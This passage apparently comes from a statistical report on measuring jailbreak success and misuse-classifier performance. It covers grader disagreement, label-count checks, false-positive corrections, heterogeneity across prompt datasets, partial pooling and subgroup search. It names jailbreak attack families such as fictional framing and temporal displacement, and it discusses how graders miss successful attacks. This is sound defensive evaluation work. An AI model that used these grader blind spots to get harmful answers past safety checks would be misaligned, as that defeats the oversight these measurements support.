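| Llama-3.1-8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 78.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 610 | 239 | 51 | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 637 | 196 | 67 | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 | 87.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 84.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of the responses but never used the "comply" label. A developer who relied on it would have reported that no attack succeeded, while the reference grader counted 128 successes. The agreement is high because refusals are common and easy to recognise. The reference grader labelled 71.6% of the responses as refusals, so a program that always answered "refuse" would have had that same rate of agreement.

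Graders that agree with the reference about equally often can still produce very different success rates. Qwen3-8B and Claude Opus 5 had similar agreement, but the success rate was 5.7% when graded by Qwen3-8B and 19.9% when graded by Claude Opus 5. On set A, the success rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across graders. The share of responses not labelled refusals varied much less in relative terms, from 38.4% to 61.4%.

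The three smallest graders labelled most of the missed successes "evasive". Bin Safi attributes this to the instructions, which describe evasive answers partly by their style, such as fiction or a general overview. Some attacks produce harmful answers in the same style, so the errors depend on the attack. On set A, the reference counted 26 successes for fictional framing and 10 for demonstration priming. Qwen3-8B labelled 2 of the 26 fictional framing successes "comply", and 8 of the 10 for demonstration priming. If we count only the successes that both the reference and Qwen3-8B recognised, the ranking of the two attacks reverses.

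A grader's size alone doesn't explain the failure, since gpt-oss-20b reported slightly more successes than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The graders that avoided it either were larger or wrote out their reasoning before choosing a label. Bin Safi did not test whether asking the small graders to reason first would help.

### What label counts can catch

Anyone who has run a grader can count its labels without running it again. If it labeled 180 responses "evasive" and none "comply", the tester has reason to read some of the evasive ones.

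When several graders have labelled the same responses, Bin Safi suggests comparing how often each grader uses each label. The check flags a grader that uses a label at most a third as often as the grader that uses it second most, provided that at least one grader gives that label to 10% or more of the responses. It includes only graders that agree with the reference more often than they would by always choosing the reference's most common label. This excludes, for example, a small model that labelled 48.3% of set A "comply".

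The check flagged the three small graders on sets A, B and C. It did not apply to set D, where no grader labelled more than 8.6% of responses "comply". Yet Llama-3.1-8B missed 39 of the reference's 41 successes on that set. The check therefore can't help when successful attacks are rare, as they should be against a well-protected model.

Total counts can also hide a failure on one kind of attack. Llama-3.3-70B passed the check on set A with 110 "comply" labels. It detected 40 of the reference's 45 successes for the temporal displacement attack family, but only 2 of the 26 for fictional framing.

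Bin Safi recommends publishing eight things with any jailbreak rate:

- the grader's exact version and size, how many times it judged each response, and how the votes were combined;
- the number of responses that each grader gave each label;
- the full grading instructions, and how much any revision changed the results;
- the rule for answers that neither refuse nor give harmful information;
- the temperature settings of the tested model and the grader, and how often the grader disagrees with itself;
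- the source of the harmful requests and the method for selecting them;
- the size and design of any human labelling, or a statement that there was none;
- both the compliance rate and the share of responses that were not refusals.

Bin Safi's own results show why some of these details matter. Changing the labelling rules after the first round of grading raised Claude Opus 5's non-refusal rate on set A from 42.3% to 58.7% for the same responses. But the list doesn't include label counts by attack family, which a reader would need to spot Llama-3.3-70B's failure.

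### Checking graders against people

The reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is only a point of comparison, and it probably misses many successes too. Volunteers labelled 99 responses from set A and 89 from set B. After weighting these samples to represent the full sets, Bin Safi estimated that 27.1% of responses in set A and 28.2% in set B gave harmful help. On the same samples, Gemini's figures were 16.5% and 14.9%.

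The human estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 22.0% to 32.2% for set A and 18.8% to 40.8% for set B. The volunteers also used a looser definition, counting brief or commonly known information if the request asked for it, whereas the graders' instructions required specific, actionable detail. The volunteers and the reference disagreed most about evasive answers, with the volunteers' labels matching fewer than half of the reference's "evasive" labels in each set.

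Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared graders with three human annotators who each labelled the same 596 responses. By majority vote, the annotators labelled about 45% of the responses harmful. The last column below, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the success rate that each grader would have reported.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Implied success rate |
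|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.901 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.621 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.571 | 3% |

The HarmBench classifier, trained for this task, missed few harmful responses but flagged some harmless ones. The three general language models were usually right when they called a response harmful, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so a developer could make a model look far safer just by switching graders.

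This doesn't show that trained classifiers are always better. Gao used small models and did not tune the instructions given to them, and the dataset was built to validate the HarmBench classifier. When Mu ran five other graders on a larger language model, two agreed with people more often than the HarmBench classifier did, and both break the judgement into smaller steps.

#### Harder responses

Graders are much less accurate when the easy cases are removed. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automatic grader had flagged as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other graders were right only slightly more often than chance.

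Accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the area of harm. When no attack was applied, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's. These figures are far below the 90.1% in Gao's test, partly because the first grader had already removed most of the plain refusals, leaving responses that were harder to grade. They therefore don't show that graders are close to chance on an ordinary test.

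False positives also accumulate when a tester tries an attack many times and counts it as successful if the grader flags any response as harmful. If the false-positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, the grader has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after they corrected for false positives.

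They recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first, correcting success rates for the grader's precision, and testing on requests whose responses graders can judge more reliably. Their benchmark, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests out of 100 on which graders were most accurate. Graders' average accuracy on these was 70%, which is probably a little too high because they used the same human labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy.

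ReliableBench makes results easier to trust for the requests it keeps, but it leaves out the requests that graders handle worst. A model that gives harmful help mainly on the excluded requests would look safe. Combining several graders isn't a dependable alternative, because on some requests all four graders nearly always agreed and were usually wrong.

### Correcting the success rate

A tester who knows a grader's recall and specificity (one minus its false-positive rate) can correct the success rate that it reports. The reported rate combines the successes that the grader recognises with its false alarms:

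reported rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders.

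Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision. This works for the HarmBench classifier on Gao's data, where it turns 53% into 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. But it can't add back successes that the grader missed, and precision changes with the share of responses that are harmful. If only 5% of responses were harmful and the classifier's recall and specificity stayed the same, it would report about 20%. Multiplying that by the precision measured on Gao's data, 0.835, would give 17%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula would give 5%.

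#### When recall differs between groups

That condition often fails when a tester compares attacks, languages or models. Suppose two kinds of attack both succeed 20% of the time, but the grader recognises 95% of the successes for the first kind and only 40% for the second.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 20% | 20% |
| Grader's specificity | 98% | 98% |
| Grader's recall | 95% | 40% |
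| Reported success rate | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| Corrected with the group's own recall | 20% | 20% |
| Corrected with the average recall (67.5%) | 28.4% | 11.6% |

The grader shows a false gap of 11.0 points between the success rates of two groups of equally successful attacks. If the groups had equal numbers of responses, its pooled agreement with human labels would be 91.9%, which would barely reveal the problem. Correcting both groups with the same average recall widens the gap to 16.8 points.

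The same grader can also hide a real difference. If the true rate in group 1 were 8.2% instead of 20%, the grader would report 9.6% for both groups.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in a comparison of two models' answers to biology questions. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same Rogan-Gladen correction to both models put it 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

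Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. The correction divides by recall + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, so it greatly magnified small errors in the estimates. Fiedler recommends reporting recall and specificity for each model in a comparison, and making weaker claims when the grader performs poorly.

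The formula can give a negative success rate if the grader marks fewer responses as successes than its false-positive rate alone would produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer review that uses the same correction, sets negative estimates to zero.

#### How much human labelling a group needs

Checking each group separately requires many human labels. Lee and colleagues give an example of a grader with 90% recall and 70% specificity that reports a rate of 30%. Even with unlimited test responses, the tester would need about 200 human-labelled responses to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 points. The same precision for each of ten attacks would require about 2,000.

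When responses are in several languages, the labellers also need to understand them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes joint government tests in ten languages, where graders differed most from human experts in Japanese and Telugu. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of AI agents in which graders disagreed with people on about 23% of one model's runs and 28% of another's. In most languages, the graders were more lenient than people, so their verdicts would make the agents look safer than they were.

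Current practice does not check graders on every group of responses. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, used 859 human-labelled responses to choose and adjust their graders. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40, with a reliability score of 0.88 for the final verdict, and a single reviewer labelled each of the rest. The responses came from ten attacks, an average of about 86 each, and included none from two attacks added to the benchmark later. Maple and colleagues excluded another attack from the results because their graders could not handle it properly.

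Maple and colleagues tested eight models, and three gave fewer unsafe responses to attack prompts than to the original requests. They say this could reflect real resistance, confusion about the altered prompts or errors by the graders. Human labels for these three models' responses to each attack would help tell these explanations apart.

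## Measuring variation between groups, including small ones

Two groups of prompts will rarely have the same measured detection rate, even if the classifier is equally good at both, because each group is only a sample of the prompts that could belong to it. A tester who measures 92% in one group and 86% in another needs to know how much of the difference is due to chance. Medical researchers face the same problem in meta-analysis, which combines many studies of one treatment or test. They use the word heterogeneity for variation in true performance beyond what chance produces. The same measures of heterogeneity work for misuse classifiers if each group of prompts is treated as a study.

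### Four measures applied to six datasets

The table below shows how Fomin's probe did on the six wholly harmful datasets in the benchmark, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Harmful prompts | Detected | Missed | Detection rate | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 472 | 48 | 90.8% | 2.29 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 171 | 229 | 42.8% | −0.29 |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 1,042 | 12 | 98.9% | 4.46 |
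| LLMail | 9,998 | 7,139 | 2,859 | 71.4% | 0.92 |
| Mosscap | 10,114 | 8,031 | 2,083 | 79.4% | 1.35 |
| Yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 577 | 457 | 55.8% | 0.23 |
| All | 23,120 | 17,432 | 5,688 | 75.4% | 1.12 |

If we treat the 23,120 prompts as one sample, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled rate runs from 74.8% to 76.0%. None of the six datasets has a detection rate in that range. The interval is a fair estimate of how the probe would do on more prompts from the same sources in the same proportions, but it doesn't reflect the differences between sources.

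The last column gives the log odds of detection, which is the natural logarithm of detected prompts divided by missed ones. Statisticians call this the logit scale and prefer it for such calculations because it has no upper or lower limit, whereas a rate must lie between 0% and 100%. A detection rate of 50% has log odds of 0, and a rate of 95% has log odds of 2.94.

#### Cochran's Q

The statistician William Cochran's Q tests whether chance alone could explain the differences. Let y be a group's log odds and v its sampling variance, which is 1/detected + 1/missed. Each group gets the weight w = 1/v, so large groups count for more, and

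Q = w₁ × (y₁ − ȳ)² + w₂ × (y₂ − ȳ)² + … + wₖ × (yₖ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the weighted average of the log odds. If all k groups had the same true detection rate, Q would average about k − 1, which is 5 here, and would exceed 11.1 only 5% of the time. For the six datasets it is about 737, so the true rates certainly differ.

Q doesn't measure how much the groups differ. It also has little power when there are few groups, and it can detect differences too small to matter when there are many large ones.

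#### I²

I² is the share of the variation in the observed results that comes from real differences instead of chance:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Negative values count as zero. For the six datasets, I² is 732 / 737, or 99.3%.

#### τ²

τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the groups' true log odds, and its square root τ is their standard deviation. Unlike I², it measures the size of the differences. The Paule–Mandel method finds it by trying different values of τ², recalculating Q each time with the weights 1/(v + τ²), until Q equals k − 1. This gives a τ of about 1.7 for the six datasets, around a centre of 1.48, which corresponds to a detection rate of 81%. A dataset one standard deviation below the centre would have a detection rate of 45%, and one that far above it would have 96%.

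The DerSimonian–Laird estimator, which was popular for many years, gives a much lower τ of 0.55. This is because it keeps the original weights, and 90% of the weight falls on LLMail and Mosscap, two large datasets with similar detection rates. Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, note that statisticians now prefer other estimators. Anyone who reports τ should name the method, since the choice can change the value this much.

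#### The prediction interval

A prediction interval gives the range in which the true rate for a new, comparable group is likely to fall. On the logit scale it is

centre ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the centre, here 0.69. The multiplier t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom and is 2.78 for six groups. The result is 1.48 ± 5.08, or −3.6 to 6.6, which corresponds to detection rates from about 3% to 99.9%.

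The DerSimonian–Laird estimate would give an interval of 43% to 95%. Although this interval looks more useful, two of the six datasets used to calculate it, InjecAgent and (narrowly) HarmBench, fall outside it.

Ferreira, Câmara and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I2 in Meta-Analysis* that τ and the prediction interval are unstable when there are few studies. There are only six datasets here, but most of the interval's width comes from the spread between them. With 30 datasets and the same τ and centre, the interval would still run from about 11% to 99%. Collecting more prompts from the same six datasets would barely narrow the interval, because the sampling error within each one is already small.

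The calculation also treats the six datasets as a random sample of all the datasets the probe might be used on. Fomin instead used what was available, and future misusers may choose prompts unlike any in these datasets. The interval therefore isn't guaranteed to contain the rates for 95% of new attacks, but it shows how little we can infer from the pooled rate of 75.4% about performance on a new source.

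### Why I² approaches 100% in large tests

An equivalent way to write I² makes its main weakness clear:

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s² is the typical sampling variance of a group's result. As groups get larger, s² shrinks towards zero and I² rises towards 100%, whatever the size of the real differences.

Suppose a classifier's true detection rates average 95% across groups, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Few operators would worry about that much variation.

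| Items per group | Standard deviation from chance | I² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 68% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 95% |

Now suppose another classifier's rates average 80% and have a standard deviation of ten points across groups. With only ten items per group, I² is about 40%. The second classifier's rates vary ten times as much as the first's, but its I² can be far lower.

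Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) simulated larger and larger versions of the trials in a real meta-analysis (*Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*). As the trials grew, I² climbed to nearly 100%, while the estimates of τ² stayed the same on average.

Detection rates are especially prone to this problem because each is a single proportion, which a large test can measure precisely. Higgins and López-López cite an overview of 134 meta-analyses of prevalence, also a single proportion, in which the median I² was 96.9%. The I² of 99.3% for Fomin's datasets is therefore unremarkable, and the evidence that their differences matter comes from the large τ and the wide prediction interval.

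Julian Higgins helped introduce I² in 2002, and a paper the following year tentatively described values of 25%, 50% and 75% as low, moderate and high. Higgins and López-López explain that these labels were meant only for randomised trials of treatments. They recommend reporting τ to describe the amount of heterogeneity, preferably with a prediction interval.

### When detection and false-positive rates move together

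Each measure above covers only one rate, but a classifier has both a detection rate and a false-positive rate. Medical researchers face the same problem with sensitivity and specificity. One hospital may call a blood test positive at a lower level than another, and one radiologist may be more willing than another to call a scan abnormal. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so the two tend to move in opposite directions from study to study.

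*Assessing variability in results in systematic reviews of diagnostic studies* (Naaktgeboren, Ochodo and colleagues, 2016) questions applying Q and I² to each rate separately, because neither measure distinguishes this threshold effect from a real difference in accuracy. The practice is still common. *Heterogeneity in Systematic Reviews of Medical Imaging Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies* (White, Phua and colleagues, 2024) examined 242 reviews and found that 185 had used I². Of those, 122 had also fitted a model that analyses the two rates together, a combination that White and colleagues consider particularly inappropriate.

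#### The bivariate model

This joint analysis is called the bivariate model. For a misuse classifier, let d be a group's true detection rate and s its specificity. The model treats the number of harmful items detected and the number of harmless items passed as random counts that depend on these rates, and assumes that

logit(d) = average for detection + u₁

logit(s) = average for specificity + u₂

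The terms u₁ and u₂ are the group's departures from the two averages. They have variances τ₁² and τ₂² and a correlation ρ (rho). If groups differ mainly in their effective threshold, ρ is strongly negative. The variance in detection that remains among groups with the same specificity is

τ₁² × (1 − ρ²)

A correlation of −0.8 leaves 36% of the variance, and a correlation of −1 leaves none, because every group then lies on the same trade-off curve between detection and false alarms.

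Nyaga and Arbyn (2022), in *Metadta*, give an extreme example from ten studies of a urine test for bladder cancer. When sensitivity and specificity were analysed separately, their I² values were 51% and 60%. The joint model estimated a correlation of −1 between the two, and the joint I² was close to zero. When they set the correlation to zero, the joint I² was 56%. The estimate of exactly −1 probably overstates the correlation's strength, since such models often produce estimates at the limit of the possible range when there are few studies.

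A threshold effect can appear even when an operator uses one threshold for all traffic, for example if the classifier gives higher scores to everything in one language. A strongly negative correlation between detection and specificity across groups would point to such shifts, and separate thresholds might then help. If detection varies widely while specificity stays the same, the classifier probably doesn't recognise some kinds of harm, and a new threshold would only exchange misses for false alarms.

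A joint I² near zero would not show that users are equally well protected. The hypothetical classifier ranked items equally well in the everyday and attack datasets, yet at the same threshold it detected 10% of the harmful prompts in the first and 75% in the second. The operator still needs to see both rates for each group.

The bivariate model has five unknowns, so Nyaga and Arbyn put the minimum at five studies. Every group should also contain both harmful and harmless items, but only six of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main results do. White and colleagues recommend plotting the two rates against each other and, if there are at least ten studies, drawing an ellipse that shows where a new study is likely to fall.

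### How many items a group needs

A perfect score in a small group is weak evidence that the classifier has a low miss rate for that group. If a classifier misses a share m of the harmful prompts in a group, the chance that it catches all n prompts in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. With 30 prompts and a 10% miss rate, this chance is 4%. A tester who sees no misses in 30 prompts therefore can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10% at the 95% confidence level.

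The highest miss rate m consistent with a perfect score on n prompts is the solution to (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05. It is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. The table gives this limit for several group sizes, along with the margin of error for a classifier that detects 80% of the group's prompts.

| Harmful prompts in group | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | Margin of error at 80% detection |
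|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | ±14 points |
| 50 | 5.8% | ±11 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | ±8 points |
| 300 | 1.0% | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | ±2 points |

GPT-4 scored perfectly on the roughly 30 CBRN requests in BELLS, but its true miss rate on such requests could still be almost 10%. A typical risk category in GuardSet-X has about 125 unsafe items, so with a perfect score there, the true miss rate could be as high as 2.4%.

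The usual formula for a margin of error fails for perfect scores. It gives a margin of zero for 30 out of 30, as if the tester had proved that the classifier never misses. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 89% to 100% for the same score.

Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 95% and 85%, a tester needs about 140 harmful prompts in each group. For rates of 95% and 90%, the tester needs about 430 in each.

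These numbers assume that each prompt provides independent evidence, but near-copies don't. Suppose a group has 300 prompts made by rewriting 30 originals in ten ways. If results for rewrites of the same original have a correlation of 0.5, survey statisticians would calculate an effective sample size of

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 55

Adding more rewrites would help very little. Even with endless rewrites, the effective size could never exceed 60, so the tester needs more originals.

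### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

A common objection to detailed breakdowns is that they produce alarming results by chance. Suppose a test has 40 groups of 50 harmful prompts, and the classifier's true detection rate is exactly 95% in every group. There is a 3.8% chance that it will miss six or more prompts in any one group and so score 88% or lower. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 40 groups is

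1 − (1 − 0.038)⁴⁰ = 79%

The tester will therefore probably find a group that looks weak but isn't. There is also a 96% chance that at least one group will have a perfect score. The tester could then report a range from 88% to 100% and offer explanations for it, even though the classifier performs equally well on all the groups.

The same noise makes selective reporting easy, because a developer can advertise the groups with good results and a critic can quote the ones with bad results. Medical research has the same problem. White and colleagues found 160 imaging reviews that looked for sources of variation through subgroup analysis or a related regression method, and only 13 of them had planned the analysis in advance.

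A tester can prevent much of this by publishing the list of groups before running the classifier and reporting results for all of them. STARD, a reporting standard for studies of medical tests, asks authors to distinguish planned analyses of variability from exploratory ones. White and colleagues recommend choosing groups based on plausible hypotheses or earlier evidence. For a misuse classifier, such groups might include languages in which the developer had little training data.

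#### Wider intervals for many groups

Noise remains even when the groups are fixed in advance, so the intervals have to allow for the number of groups. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by that number. With 40 groups and a permitted error of 5%, each group gets an interval with 99.875% confidence instead of 95%.

For the group that scored 88%, the ordinary Wilson interval runs from 76.2% to 94.4%. It excludes the true rate of 95%, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the group is weak. The corrected interval runs from about 66% to 96% and includes the true rate.

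The correction also makes real failures harder to find. With only 50 prompts, a group with a true rate of 85% would usually look no different from the rest. But a group with a true rate of 10% would stand out under any correction, so the objection to small groups is much weaker for failures of that size. The objection is strongest for modest gaps, which are also the most likely to come from disputed labels.

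### Partial pooling

Another way to reduce the noise is partial pooling, in which each group's estimate draws on the results of the other groups. It is a compromise between taking a small group's score at face value and giving every group the same average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses the formula

estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (observed score − average)

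where τ² is the variance of the true scores between groups and σ² is the sampling variance of this group's score. The fraction lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 for large groups, which keep their own scores, and smaller for small groups, whose scores move towards the average. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage.

Suppose true detection rates average 95% across groups, with a standard deviation of three points. If a group of 50 prompts has an observed rate of 88%, its true rate is estimated at 91.6%, because sampling error accounts for about half of the expected variation in observed rates. For a group of 500 prompts with the same observed rate, the estimate would be 88.7%.

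*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proves that partially pooled estimates have a smaller average squared error than separate ones if the groups' true scores follow the distribution in the model. Partial pooling multiplies the average squared error by the same fraction, τ² / (τ² + σ²), which cuts it by about half in the example with 50 prompts.

#### What happens to a group that really fails

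A group with a severe failure may not fit that distribution. Suppose 39 of 40 groups score 95% and the last scores 10%, with 50 prompts in each. A tester who had used earlier data to fix the distribution's standard deviation at three percentage points would estimate the failing group's detection rate at 67%, which would hide most of the failure.

If the tester instead estimates the spread from all 40 groups, the failing group makes τ much larger. That group's estimate is then about 18%, which is still too high but makes the problem clear. The method works better when the tester estimates the spread from the data rather than assuming it beforehand. Publishing the raw counts beside the pooled estimates lets readers see how far pooling moved each group's estimate.

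#### Mixed models in AI evaluation

In practice, testers usually apply partial pooling through a generalized linear mixed model. For a misuse classifier, a simple version would be

log odds of detection = overall average + group effect + prompt effect

The tester assumes that the group effects come from one distribution and the prompt effects from another, and uses the model to estimate the spread of each. If a test contains many rewrites of the same prompt, the tester can give them a shared effect to avoid treating them as independent prompts.

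In their report for NIST, Keller and colleagues recommend mixed models, which they tested on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, a well-specified mixed model gives about the same average scores as simpler methods but narrower intervals for performance on similar, unseen questions. It requires more assumptions, some of which the tester can check against the data.

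The statistical models can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. The averages don't show that results on the table task varied more between questions but were more consistent when a model repeated a question. A developer would look for hard questions in the table task and unstable answers in the logic task.

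*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar framework from UK AISI. It is Bayesian, so it starts from a stated range of plausible values, called a prior, and updates that range with the test results. The researchers designed it partly for expensive tests of AI agents, where each test may have fewer than 20 results.

In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The pooled score is about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domain scores, with an interval wide enough to cover both. This estimate is less affected by the number of questions in each domain, but because the two scores differ so much, their average still doesn't describe performance in either domain.

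The prior can strongly affect the estimates when there is little data. In the same example, the prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its weight below about 0.2 on the logit scale, while the spread between Fomin's six datasets (τ) is about 1.7. The data easily outweigh the prior when there are thousands of questions, but with a few small groups, the prior could pull the estimate for a failing group much too close to the average. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what results a prior implies before fitting the model.

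They also argue that their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates all the groups together. This is reasonable, since shrinkage pulls the extreme scores that chance produces toward the average. But this protection depends on the model correctly describing how groups vary, so a tester who isn't sure of the model has reason to check any surprising group with new prompts.

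Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, a rule that is risky when applied to small groups. A group with 27 detections in 30 prompts has an interval of roughly 75% to 97%. A large group's interval of 94% to 96% fits inside it, so a tester using this rule would call the two groups equivalent even though the small group's true rate could be 80%. To support a claim of equivalence, the tester should first decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the data exclude a difference that large.

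Testers can also use the data to help decide whether to pool. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared how people with access to a language model and people with only the internet performed on five biology tasks. The researchers fitted statistical models that treated the tasks separately and others that partially pooled them, then used cross-validation to compare how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. They chose a pooled model that also allowed for differences in skill between participants.

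### Groups that nobody listed in advance

All of these methods require a list of groups, and a classifier may fail on a combination that no one thought to include. It might handle a language well and long prompts well but miss long prompts in that language. Subgroup search looks for such combinations automatically.

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that builds groups from combinations of the items' recorded properties, such as "women in rural areas" in medical data, and calculates how far each group's AUC falls below the AUC for the whole dataset. To save time, it skips a branch of the search when it can prove that no narrower group in that branch would score high enough to be included in the results.

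The number of possible groups grows quickly as properties are combined. With ten recorded properties that each take five values, there are 147,425 groups defined by up to four properties. If a classifier performed equally well on every group and the tester checked each one at the usual 5% significance level, about 7,400 would appear to differ from the rest by chance.

SubROC therefore uses one part of the data to search for weak groups and another to test them. For each candidate group, it draws 1,000 random sets of items from the second part, each matching the candidate's size and balance of positive and negative items. It counts how many of these sets have a performance gap at least as large as the candidate's. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the groups that pass.

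Siegl and colleagues compared this full procedure with a basic search that listed the groups with the largest fall in AUC. The table shows the results for four of their datasets, averaged over the top five groups.

| Dataset | Basic search: average size | Basic search: fall in AUC | Basic search: significant | Full procedure: average size | Full procedure: fall in AUC | Full procedure: significant |
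|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 25 | 0.95 | 1 of 5 | 6,753 | 0.05 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult | 27 | 0.92 | 0 of 5 | 6,492 | 0.06 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank | 22 | 0.83 | 0 of 5 | 311 | 0.16 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit | 24 | 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 1,506 | 0.12 | 38 of 100 |

The basic search found apparently severe failures in groups barely above the 20-item minimum, but almost none of them passed the test. The full procedure gives more weight to large, balanced groups, so it found smaller weaknesses that were more often real. On a fifth dataset of only 690 items, none of its 41 candidates passed.

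Siegl and colleagues also planted a weakness by reversing a model's scores for a group of 54 items, which cut the group's AUC from 0.90 to 0.10. The full procedure ranked close matches to this group at the top of its list, but the basic search missed it. Searches based on two other performance measures also missed it, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a classifier has no weak groups.

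A search can use only recorded properties. If a benchmark stores each prompt's language and length but not its attack type, the search can't find a weakness in one attack type unless that type happens to correlate with language or length. If a test set contains only harmful prompts, the tester would also have to search for low detection rates instead of low AUCs.

Even a real weakness will usually look worse in the data that revealed it, because the search favours groups that were also unlucky. In the example of 40 equally good groups, the worst group scored 88% or lower in most tests, but on 50 new prompts it would average 95%. Siegl and colleagues split their data into four parts, for training the model, searching for weak groups, testing significance and evaluating the results. A tester who does the same with jailbreaks should keep all rewrites of one original prompt in the same part,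 or the parts will not be independent and the same chance results may recur. If the developer then retrains the classifier on prompts from the weak group, they need another set of prompts, used in neither the search nor the training, to measure the improvement.

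## What medical test reporting standards require

Medical researchers faced misleading test scores long before AI developers did. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* traces the problem to 1978, when the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein reported that a test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients. Many researchers still kept publishing single figures without explaining how they had found their patients or how ill the patients were.

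In 2003, a group of researchers and journal editors published STARD, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) sets out the current version, a checklist of 30 items chosen to help readers judge whether a study is biased and whether its results apply to their own patients.

STARD covers what authors disclose about a study, not how they run it. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016), which explains the reason for each item, does not specify whether the people who read a scan should know the patient's diagnosis. It only requires the report to state whether they knew it. A badly designed study can therefore comply with every item, and readers of the report have to know how each design affects the results.

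### Severe cases and healthy controls

Tests usually detect advanced disease more easily than early disease. Cohen and colleagues cite exercise tests for coronary artery disease, which detected 39% of patients with one diseased vessel, 58% of those with two and 77% of those with three. If 80% of a hospital's patients had three diseased vessels, 10% had two and 10% had one, the hospital would measure a sensitivity of 71%. If 80% had one diseased vessel, 10% had two and 10% had three, it would measure 45% with the same test.

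*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines a spectrum effect as variation in a test's performance between subgroups of a population. Specificity, for example, varies because healthy people produce fewer false positives than people with another illness that resembles the disease. According to the paper, a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. Misuse classifiers undergo the same shift when they move from a benchmark in which half the examples are harmful to ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare.

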